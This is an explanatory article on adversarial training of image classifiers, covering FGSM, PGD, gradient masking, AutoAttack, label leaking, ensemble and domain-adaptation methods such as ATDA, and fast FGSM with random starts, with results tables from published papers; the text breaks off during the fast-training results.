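# Adversarial training on one attack: whether robustness carries over to others, and what happens to the decision boundary

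## What adversarial training does and what counts as an attack type

Adversarial training makes neural classifiers harder to fool. A neural classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, most often images, into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a copy of an input that the network mislabels, even though the changes are so small that a person may not notice them. Almost every input that an ordinary network classifies correctly has an adversarial example close to it. Adversarial training trains the network on these copies with their correct labels, and continually generates new ones as the network changes.

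Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Their network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of attacked images without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from choosing damaging changes. But the same attack generated the altered images for both training and testing, so these results don't show whether the gain carries over to other attacks. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a different attack.

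### The decision boundary and the distance to it

An input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true class. This loss is near zero when p_y is near one. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss.

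The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where two classes tie for the largest logit, and the predicted class changes across it. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary. This distance depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

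A toy classifier with two coordinates and two classes makes the difference concrete. Let its score, the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b

A positive score s means class A, a negative score means class B, and the boundary is the straight line s = 0. To move an input with score 1 to the boundary, an attacker has to lower the score by 1, and the smallest change to the input that does this depends on the norm.

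| Norm | Largest fall in score per unit of size | Cheapest change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−1/7, −1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| L1 | the larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | (0, −1/4) | 1/4 = 0.25 |

An L∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attack moves both by the full amount. Under L2, the shortest path is perpendicular to the line. Under L1, the attack changes only the coordinate with the larger weight. The same input therefore has three margins to the same boundary, each with a different nearest point.

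In general, nobody can compute a deep network's margin exactly. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that approximates the boundary as flat, steps to that flat boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The distance between the original input and the altered one is an upper bound on the margin, as it is for any successful attack. On three sets of small images, they found that the boundary moves closer to the images during ordinary training, even while the test error is still falling. Adversarial training considerably reduced this movement.

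### An objective with an attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over labelled inputs (x, y), and δ is a change to the input. The perturbation set S contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, S is often the set of all changes whose L∞ norm is at most a radius ε = 8/255, which means each pixel can change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

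The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to the input. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this loss as low as possible. The formula is attractive because the maximum covers every allowed change, so if it is small enough for a given input, none of those changes can alter the predicted label.

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly in practice, because even a small colour image has about three thousand coordinates and the loss, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks. Training therefore uses an attack algorithm to approximate it. The attack returns some δ in S, the training step updates the weights on x + δ as if it were an ordinary example, and the process repeats. The loss at that δ is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low training loss can mean either that S contains no damaging change or that the attack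 missed one. Many of the problems with adversarial training that uses little compute arise because the attack misses damaging changes.

### One step or many

The cheapest stand-in is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by pretending that the loss is linear around x. Let g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) be the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each coordinate. Under the linear assumption a change δ raises the loss by g·δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the best one can do is to move each by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

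x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is exact on the toy classifier. The gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of (3, 4) at every point, so its signs are always (−1, −1), and FGSM lowers the score by 7ε. No other change within the same L∞ radius can lower it by more, so FGSM succeeds whenever any attack within that radius could. The score falls to 0.02 at ε = 0.14, which leaves the label unchanged, and to −0.05 at ε = 0.15, which flips it.

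The argument fails when the boundary is curved, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and its signs may change further along the step. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, each with its own effective weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM copy lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, though FGSM often works anyway. A full-size step can also jump over a pocket of misclassified inputs, and training on such steps sometimes ends in a sudden collapse of robustness, known as catastrophic overfitting.

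Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by taking many small steps and measuring the gradient afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is usually well below ε. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the projection Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. Runs often begin at a random allowed point instead of at x. This update is the L∞ version; the L2 version replaces the signs of the gradient with the gradient scaled to a fixed length.

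To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They also found damaging changes that pointed against the gradient at the starting image, which FGSM by construction can never produce. The evidence from these runs is good, but, as they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak that no run reached.

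### When the gradient leads nowhere

PGD relies on gradients, so it can fail under gradient masking, when a network's gradients no longer lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. The toy classifier shows how easily this can happen. Multiplying its weights and its constant b by 1,000 raises the input's score to 1,000 but leaves every prediction, the boundary and all three margins in the table unchanged. It also pushes the probability of the correct class so close to one that a computer rounds it to exactly one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves from that input and the classifier looks perfectly robust at any radius.

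Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found much the same thing in a published defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, held up. The paper also lists signs that gradients may be masked: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail, or an attack with no limit on size does not always succeed. Later work, such as *Measuring the False Sense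 of Security* (2022), treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it.

Another symptom of gradient masking is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attacks should therefore be stronger. When they aren't, masking is the likely reason, because the black-box attacker doesn't use the model's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) built adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferred them to the target, which got past defences that masked their gradients.

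AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled, is a response to all this. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, so that multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes nothing, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
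- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with a budget of 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are robust. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

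AutoAttack is still the common test of robustness, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that it doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. Their own attack ensembles matched or beat it on 12 of 13 defences under L2 and on up to 10 of 13 under L∞. An AutoAttack score is best read as an upper limit on true robust accuracy, usually a fairly tight one.

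### Another algorithm, or another perturbation set

"Does robustness carry over to other attacks?" is really two questions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Sometimes the other attack is a different algorithm searching the same perturbation set S. For example, a network trained on FGSM with ε = 8/255 under L∞ might be tested against PGD or Square Attack with the same ε and norm. The min-max objective already covers this case because it targets the worst change in S, regardless of which algorithm finds it. A network that withstands the worst change to an input would resist every algorithm that searches S. If robustness fails to carry over on the training images themselves, the training attack was too weak or the network learned to mask its gradients. The natural thing to try is a stronger search during training.

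In other cases the attack uses a different perturbation set, such as another norm, a larger radius, a rotation or a blur. Changes outside S never enter the objective, so even solving the inner maximization exactly doesn't guarantee robustness to them. The toy classifier shows that improving robustness to one set can reduce robustness to another. Changing its weights from (3, 4) to (5, 0) while keeping the score at 1 raises the L∞ margin from 1/7 to 1/5, leaves the L2 margin at 1/5, and lowers the L1 margin from 1/4 to 1/5. At an L∞ radius of 0.15, the new classifier is robust and the old one is not, while at an L1 radius of 0.22 the reverse is true. This happens even with a perfect attack search, because rotating the boundary moved it farther from the input in L∞ distance but closer in L1 distance.

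A larger radius in the same norm also counts as a new perturbation set. When Scionis and colleagues tested radii other than the benchmark's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs) moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Experiments that change both the algorithm and the perturbation set are even harder to interpret. If a network trained on FGSM under L∞ fails against a multi-step L2 attack, the failure alone does not show whether the search during training was too weak or the perturbation set was too narrow.

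For classifiers in use, the choice of perturbation set may well be the larger worry. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, although it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The taxonomy also describes attacks from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people wearing masks or presenting deepfakes. In another case, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising the changes, and a crop can easily change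 pixels by far more than 8/255.

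## Networks trained on FGSM, and the attempt to fix them by domain adaptation

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on an equal mix of two losses, one on the clean (unaltered) image and one on its FGSM copy:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Training on the FGSM copies also improved accuracy on clean digits. A larger version of the network misclassified 1.14% of them without adversarial training and about 0.78% with it.

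The adversarially trained network in that paper misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the original network. The gap is small, but a transferred attack that beats a white-box one is a symptom of gradient masking, which was probably less clear when the paper was published.

### From digits to photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with attacked copies. They drew ε at random for each copy, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε.

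Their main training attack was a relative of FGSM. It takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely (y_LL), where FGSM takes one step away from the true class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

At ε = 16, this training raised accuracy under the same one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any single one-step attack gave some robustness to every other one-step attack they tried, but this did not carry over to multi-step attacks. When the attack took many steps towards the least likely class, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, against 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under many small FGSM steps, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, 23.2% against 25.9%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, saw no benefit, and suspected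 that they needed much larger networks.

Multi-step examples made on one network fooled another less often than one-step examples did. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56% of FGSM examples made on one also fooled the other, compared with 46% of those made with many small FGSM steps and 13% of those made with many steps towards the least likely class. An attacker without the weights would therefore do best with one-step attacks, which the network trained on FGSM seemed to resist.

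### How FGSM gives away the label

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked images at ε = 8, so the attack was helping the classifier. They called this effect label leaking and traced it to FGSM's use of the true label.

FGSM follows the gradient of the loss for the true class, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that class. In the toy classifier with weights (3, 4), it adds (−ε, −ε) to every input of class A and (+ε, +ε) to every input of class B, so the added pattern is enough to identify the class. A deep network's patterns differ from image to image, but one step of fixed size in each pixel is still a simple, predictable change. Training pairs a huge number of these patterns with the correct labels, so the network can learn to classify by the pattern. At test time the evaluator also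 runs FGSM with the true labels, which adds the same hint to the test images. The network then correctly classifies some images that it gets wrong when they are clean, and if there are enough of these, accuracy under attack rises above clean accuracy.

The controls are consistent with this explanation. With the least-likely-class step, which never uses the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also found leaked labels in the 2014 digit classifier, but in only 79 of 10,000 test images, few enough to have gone unnoticed.

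An obvious fix is to keep FGSM but replace the true label with the network's own prediction. This variant was recommended for testing networks, but training on it worked badly on ImageNet. After 90,000 training steps, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Training with the least-likely-class step reached 72.2% in the same comparison.

The hint in the pixels probably doesn't fully explain label leaking. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. They measured how well the loss gradient at a clean CIFAR-10 image correlates with the gradient at its FGSM copy. After one-step adversarial training, the correlation dropped quickly as ε grew, and it was slightly negative between roughly ε = 1 and ε = 3 (out of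 255). Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss. The FGSM step then raises the loss at first but starts to lower it again, and may end at a point that doesn't fool the network. On this account, the network has bent its loss surface around the image, which would explain label leaking without any hint in the pixels, though both could be happening at once.

### Gradients that are worse than random

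*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why one-step training would favour such bending. A network can reach a low training loss without being robust if its gradient at the clean image is so misleading that the one-step attack misses the damaging changes. The paper called this solution a degenerate minimum.

They then looked for it in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. All the attacks below use full knowledge of the weights, target the least likely class and limit the perturbation to ε = 16/256.

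| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after many | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm at the clean image | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under a random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
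| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The gradients of the adversarially trained network had not vanished. They were larger than before, but they pointed somewhere unhelpful. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature very close to the image, with a different slope further out. This suggested a cheap way round the problem, which is to leave the immediate neighbourhood of the image before computing the gradient. The resulting attack, R+FGSM, takes a random step of size α and spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step:

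x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)), with the gradient taken at x′

No pixel moves by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack stays inside the perturbation set, and it needs only one gradient. The fifth row of the table gives the least-likely-class version with α = ε/2. This version more than doubled the error of the adversarially trained network. It also caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction worked better than the network's own gradient for the first half of the attack.

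Transferred attacks also showed that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack itself, as well as hardening the network against a fixed attack. One-step examples made on Inception v4, a different network without adversarial training, fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for examples made on that network itself. An attacker could therefore do better without the network's weights than by using them for a one-step attack. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were weak even against an undefended one. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

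The paper also roughly maps the space of adversarial examples around an image. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for mutually perpendicular changes that partly follow the gradient and flip the label. At ε of 10 or more, about 80% of images had no such change on the adversarially trained network, and most of the others had 90 or more. For most images, then, the gradient no longer led to an adversarial example, but for a minority the defence had done very little.

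A network trained on R+FGSM classified more than 90% of handwritten digits correctly under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Later attempts to train on randomised FGSM worked for a while and then collapsed at larger radii.

### Attacks borrowed from other networks

The degenerate minimum exists because the attack uses the gradients of the network being trained. Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, picking the source network at random for each batch. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples from those fixed networks by changing the shape of its own loss surface.

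Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with 20 transferred attacks, made on networks that were not used in training. The error rates below are for ImageNet at ε = 16/256, and the last column gives the error rate under the worst of the 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | One step, weights known | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
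| Inception v3, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, plus two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, plus three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, plus two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Most of the gain on transferred attacks came with the first two fixed networks. Adding the third lowered the worst error by only 0.6 points and made the trained network considerably less robust to the one-step attack. So generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained seems to matter more than using a variety of them. The gradients also became somewhat more useful. For Inception ResNet v2, a single step now reached 14% of the multi-step loss, up from 8%.

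The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against transferred attacks. A high average can hide low accuracy against particular attacks, however. The denoising method that won the final matched that average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of the attacks. Ensemble training also did not reduce the original weakness to attackers who knew the weights. When they used R+FGSM-style or multi-step attacks, the error rates were about as high as for the network trained only on its own adversarial examples.

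### How far the boundary moved

If one-step training mostly damages gradients, the decision boundary should have moved only a little. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this on handwritten digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They moved each image in the direction of a one-step L2 attack on an undefended network until that network's label changed, which took an average distance of 1.64. They then found where a second network's label changed along the same line and measured the distance between the two boundaries. The mean distance was 0.32 when the second network was also undefended and 0.63 when it had been adversarially trained.

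The attack used changes of L2 size 5. The first network's margin in that direction plus the gap between the two networks' boundaries is 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, so an average attack goes well past both boundaries and transfers. The measurement doesn't use the defended network's gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it.

The gap is still a fairly crude measure. It is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the boundary moved away from the image or towards it. It also covers only one direction per image, chosen by attacking a different network. Even if the whole increase of 0.31 were outward movement, it would be a modest change, about a fifth of the original 1.64.

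### Clean and attacked images as two domains

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* applied a guarantee from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on data from one source (a domain) and used on data from another. The paper treats each attack as a domain. A network that resists the transferred attacks used in training then has bounded error on a new attack, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) turned the same idea into a training method called adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA). Their paper, *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, was presented at the ICLR conference in 2019.

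The allowed changes under L∞ form a box around the image, usually called the L∞ ball. FGSM moves each pixel by the full ε, so its examples always lie at the corners of the box, and training never covers the inside. Song and colleagues argued that a network trained on clean images and these few extreme points overfits to both. They proposed to treat clean images as one domain and attacked images as a second domain with too few samples, and to make their representations in the network's last layer similar.

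*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) contradicts this diagnosis. It found that training works when the attack takes several steps to find a corner of the box where the loss is high enough, and that sampling the inside of the box is not the cause. The remedy can still work, because a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs restrains the network whichever points the attack supplies.

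ATDA makes its attacked images with the predicted-label version of FGSM, to avoid label leaking. Below, φ(x) is the vector of K logits for an image x, D is the set of clean images in a batch, and A is the set of their attacked copies. Three losses align D and A.

The covariance loss compares how the logits vary together, where C is the K × K covariance matrix of a group's logits and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values:

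L_cov = (1/K²) · ‖C(D) − C(A)‖₁

The mean loss compares the average logit vectors:

L_mean = (1/K) · ‖mean of φ over D − mean of φ over A‖₁

Neither of these uses labels, and that leaves a hole. The two groups could agree perfectly in mean and covariance while the attacked shirts sit where the clean coats are. The class-centre loss is there to close it. For each class j the method keeps a running centre c_j, the typical logit vector of that class over clean and attacked images together, and it compares each image's distance to its own centre with its distance to every other centre:

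L_centre = 1 / ((K − 1)(|D| + |A|)) · Σₓ Σ_{j ≠ y} softplus( ‖φ(x) − c_y‖₁ − ‖φ(x) − c_j‖₁ )

Here x runs over both groups, y is the true class of x, and softplus(a) = ln(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of max(a, 0). An image at distance 2 from its own centre and 5 from another contributes softplus(−3) ≈ 0.05 for that pair. With the distances swapped, it contributes about 3.05. After each batch, every centre moves slightly towards the logits of its class.

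The full objective adds the usual cross-entropy on both groups, with λ = 1/3 in all the experiments:

L = L_CE(D) + L_CE(A) + λ · (L_cov + L_mean + L_centre)

Before ATDA, Na and colleagues had penalised the distance between the network's representations of each clean image and its attacked copy. On handwritten digits, with only one-step examples used in training, this raised accuracy against many-step FGSM attacks from 60.2% to 88.9%. But a network can also reduce these distances by shrinking all its representations, which matters for ATDA too. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a heavy penalty made the classes overlap until training diverged.

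### What the alignment gained

Song and colleagues compared ATDA with ordinary training, training on predicted-label FGSM, ensemble adversarial training, and a method by Wong and Kolter that minimises a provable bound on the worst loss. They used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing, ε = 0.1), SVHN (photographed house numbers, ε = 0.02), CIFAR-10, and the 100-class CIFAR-100 (both ε = 4/255). They ran the provable method only on the two easier datasets because it takes so much computation. The momentum attack takes multiple steps and carries over part of the direction of earlier ones. All four attacks used the weights of the network under attack.

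| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | R+FGSM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.5% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| | FGSM | 90.9% | 88.8% | 7.4% | 31.2% | 9.4% |
| | Ensemble | 90.8% | 89.0% | 4.3% | 31.6% | 6.6% |
| | Provable | 76.9% | 67.4% | 66.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| | ATDA | 85.5% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 77.0% | 68.8% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 84.9% | 19.6% | 3.6% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
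| | FGSM | 86.6% | 52.1% | 44.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% |
| | Ensemble | 88.6% | 47.1% | 34.4% | 67.6% | 36.6% |
| | Provable | 58.5% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 49.5% | 41.2% |
| | ATDA | 82.9% | 57.2% | 53.2% | 70.6% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 86.9% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| | FGSM | 86.2% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 70.2% | 50.5% |
| | Ensemble | 86.0% | 46.7% | 43.5% | 67.5% | 44.5% |
| | ATDA | 84.8% | 60.7% | 58.1% | 73.2% | 59.0% |
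| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 59.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| | FGSM | 58.7% | 17.7% | 18.0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| | Ensemble | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 31.1% | 13.2% |
| | ATDA | 61.6% | 29.3% | 26.2% | 43.0% | 27.3% |

Plain FGSM training on Fashion-MNIST showed the problem ATDA was designed to fix, with 88.8% accuracy under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD. Its low accuracy under R+FGSM suggests masked gradients. ATDA cut the difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy from 81 points to under 10, though clean accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

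On CIFAR, at this small radius, plain FGSM training already carried over to PGD (on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.4% under FGSM and 49.5% under PGD), so there was little failure of transfer to fix. ATDA added 8.3 points under FGSM and 8.6 under PGD. This is a gain in robustness, but it doesn't seem to show better generalisation from one attack to others. The gain also didn't extend to transferred attacks. Against those, ATDA scored 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and FGSM training 80.5%, while on SVHN ATDA scored about four points lower than FGSM training.

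Song and colleagues also measured the distance between the mean logits for clean Fashion-MNIST images and for their FGSM copies. It was 2.174 for the ordinary network, 5.353 after FGSM training and 0.005 with ATDA. FGSM training moved the two means further apart even though nearly all the FGSM images were classified correctly, which would make sense if the network had learned to recognise the attack. The tiny distance for ATDA is harder to interpret, because ATDA's losses minimise it directly and because shrinking all the logits would reduce it without moving the decision boundary.

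In the ablation, which added the losses to FGSM training one at a time, the covariance and mean losses produced most of the improvement. The class-centre loss alone usually helped, but not consistently across datasets. Using all three worked slightly better than using only the covariance and mean losses.

Adding the same losses to PGD training, with ten steps of ε/4 and a random start, raised PGD accuracy from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 30.9% on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by a point on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, PGD training with and without these losses scored 19.6% on clean images and under every attack, as a network that gives every image the same label would. Oddly, ATDA with one-step examples (58.1%) beat plain PGD training (53.0%) on CIFAR-10, so either alignment helps more than a much better attack search, or the PGD baseline was weak.

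### The retests of 2021

Every attack in these experiments follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the PGD used for testing always started at the clean image. Each accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and a ranking of methods holds only if the attacks overestimate robustness by about the same amount for each. That assumption is risky for ATDA, which reshapes the logits from which the attacks get their gradient. However, PGD was stronger than FGSM, and transferred attacks were much weaker than white-box attacks, so ATDA did not show the usual signs of gradient masking.

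Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, used AutoAttack, released in 2020, to retest the method of Song and colleagues on CIFAR-10 alongside their own successor to it, DIAL. DIAL trains a second classifier to tell clean from attacked images by their internal features, and trains the main network to produce features that the classifier cannot tell apart. This replaces a fixed formula for the distance between the two domains, clean and attacked images. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD, 2021), used a similar method and justified it with a bound from domain adaptation theory: error on attacked images is at most the error on clean images, plus half a measure of how well any classifier of a given kind can tell the two domains apart, plus a constant.

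Both teams trained with multi-step attacks at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and both included TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises the difference between the network's output probabilities on each clean image and on its attacked copy. The teams used different networks, so results can be compared only within each paper.

| Retest | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | PGD training | 85.1% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
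| | TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 53.1% |
| | Song and colleagues' method | 76.9% | 43.3% | 40.2% |
| | DIAL, cross-entropy version | 90.0% | 52.1% | 47.3% |
| | DIAL, version with a TRADES-like penalty | 85.3% | 58.4% | 53.8% |
| Bashivan and colleagues | PGD training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| | TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| | AFD, best version under PGD | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

Song and colleagues' method scored more than 11 points below plain PGD training at this radius, which is about twice the one in the original CIFAR experiments. Masked gradients don't seem to explain the gap, since the method's score fell by only three points from PGD to AutoAttack, less than the score of PGD training did. Levi and colleagues don't say whether they trained the one-step or the PGD version, and their comparison deserves some caution because they invented a rival method. In the same retest, Song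 and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than PGD training on handwritten digits under PGD.

AFD has the opposite problem. It led TRADES by six points under PGD but trailed it by six under AutoAttack. Bashivan and colleagues also reported large gains averaged over many radii, including for attacks not used in training. Those gains nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, where AFD scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD training 0.22 and TRADES 0.25. The bound is mathematically sound, but it concerns the strongest attack and the best possible discriminator, while training uses only one attack and one discriminator, neither of them optimal.

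Aligning each image with its adversarial version gave the most consistent results. TRADES, which does this, beat PGD training under AutoAttack in both papers. DIAL did well with a similar penalty but scored 6.4 points lower with plain cross-entropy, though its clean accuracy was then much higher. Adding domain-adversarial training to the TRADES-like penalty gave a gain of 0.7 points over TRADES.

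Forcing agreement between clean and attacked images can also do harm, at least without labels. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) studied classifiers that have to adapt from labelled images to unlabelled ones from another source while staying robust. The constraint lowered clean accuracy a lot and added little robustness, because it can pull the clean prediction to the wrong class just as easily as it can correct the attacked one. The paper proposes separating adaptation from robustness training and dropping the direct constraint between clean and attacked images.

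## How one-step training distorts the decision boundary

By 2019, researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training as a way to make a classifier robust. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it with one small change, starting each attack from a random perturbation. The idea came from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that also takes full-size FGSM steps but produces classifiers that resist PGD. Free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. That perturbation was made for other images and is a poor starting point for new ones, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from not starting at the clean image.

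### FGSM with a random start

Their attack adds random noise to every pixel and then takes one step:

η = uniform random noise between −ε and ε in each pixel

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and clip limits each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. The network trains on x + δ. The older R+FGSM took two steps of ε/2, so it could change each pixel only by −ε, 0 or ε. On handwritten digits, ten runs of R+FGSM training averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the result depended mostly on chance. Ten runs with the new attack averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

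The CIFAR-10 results below are for ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
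| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
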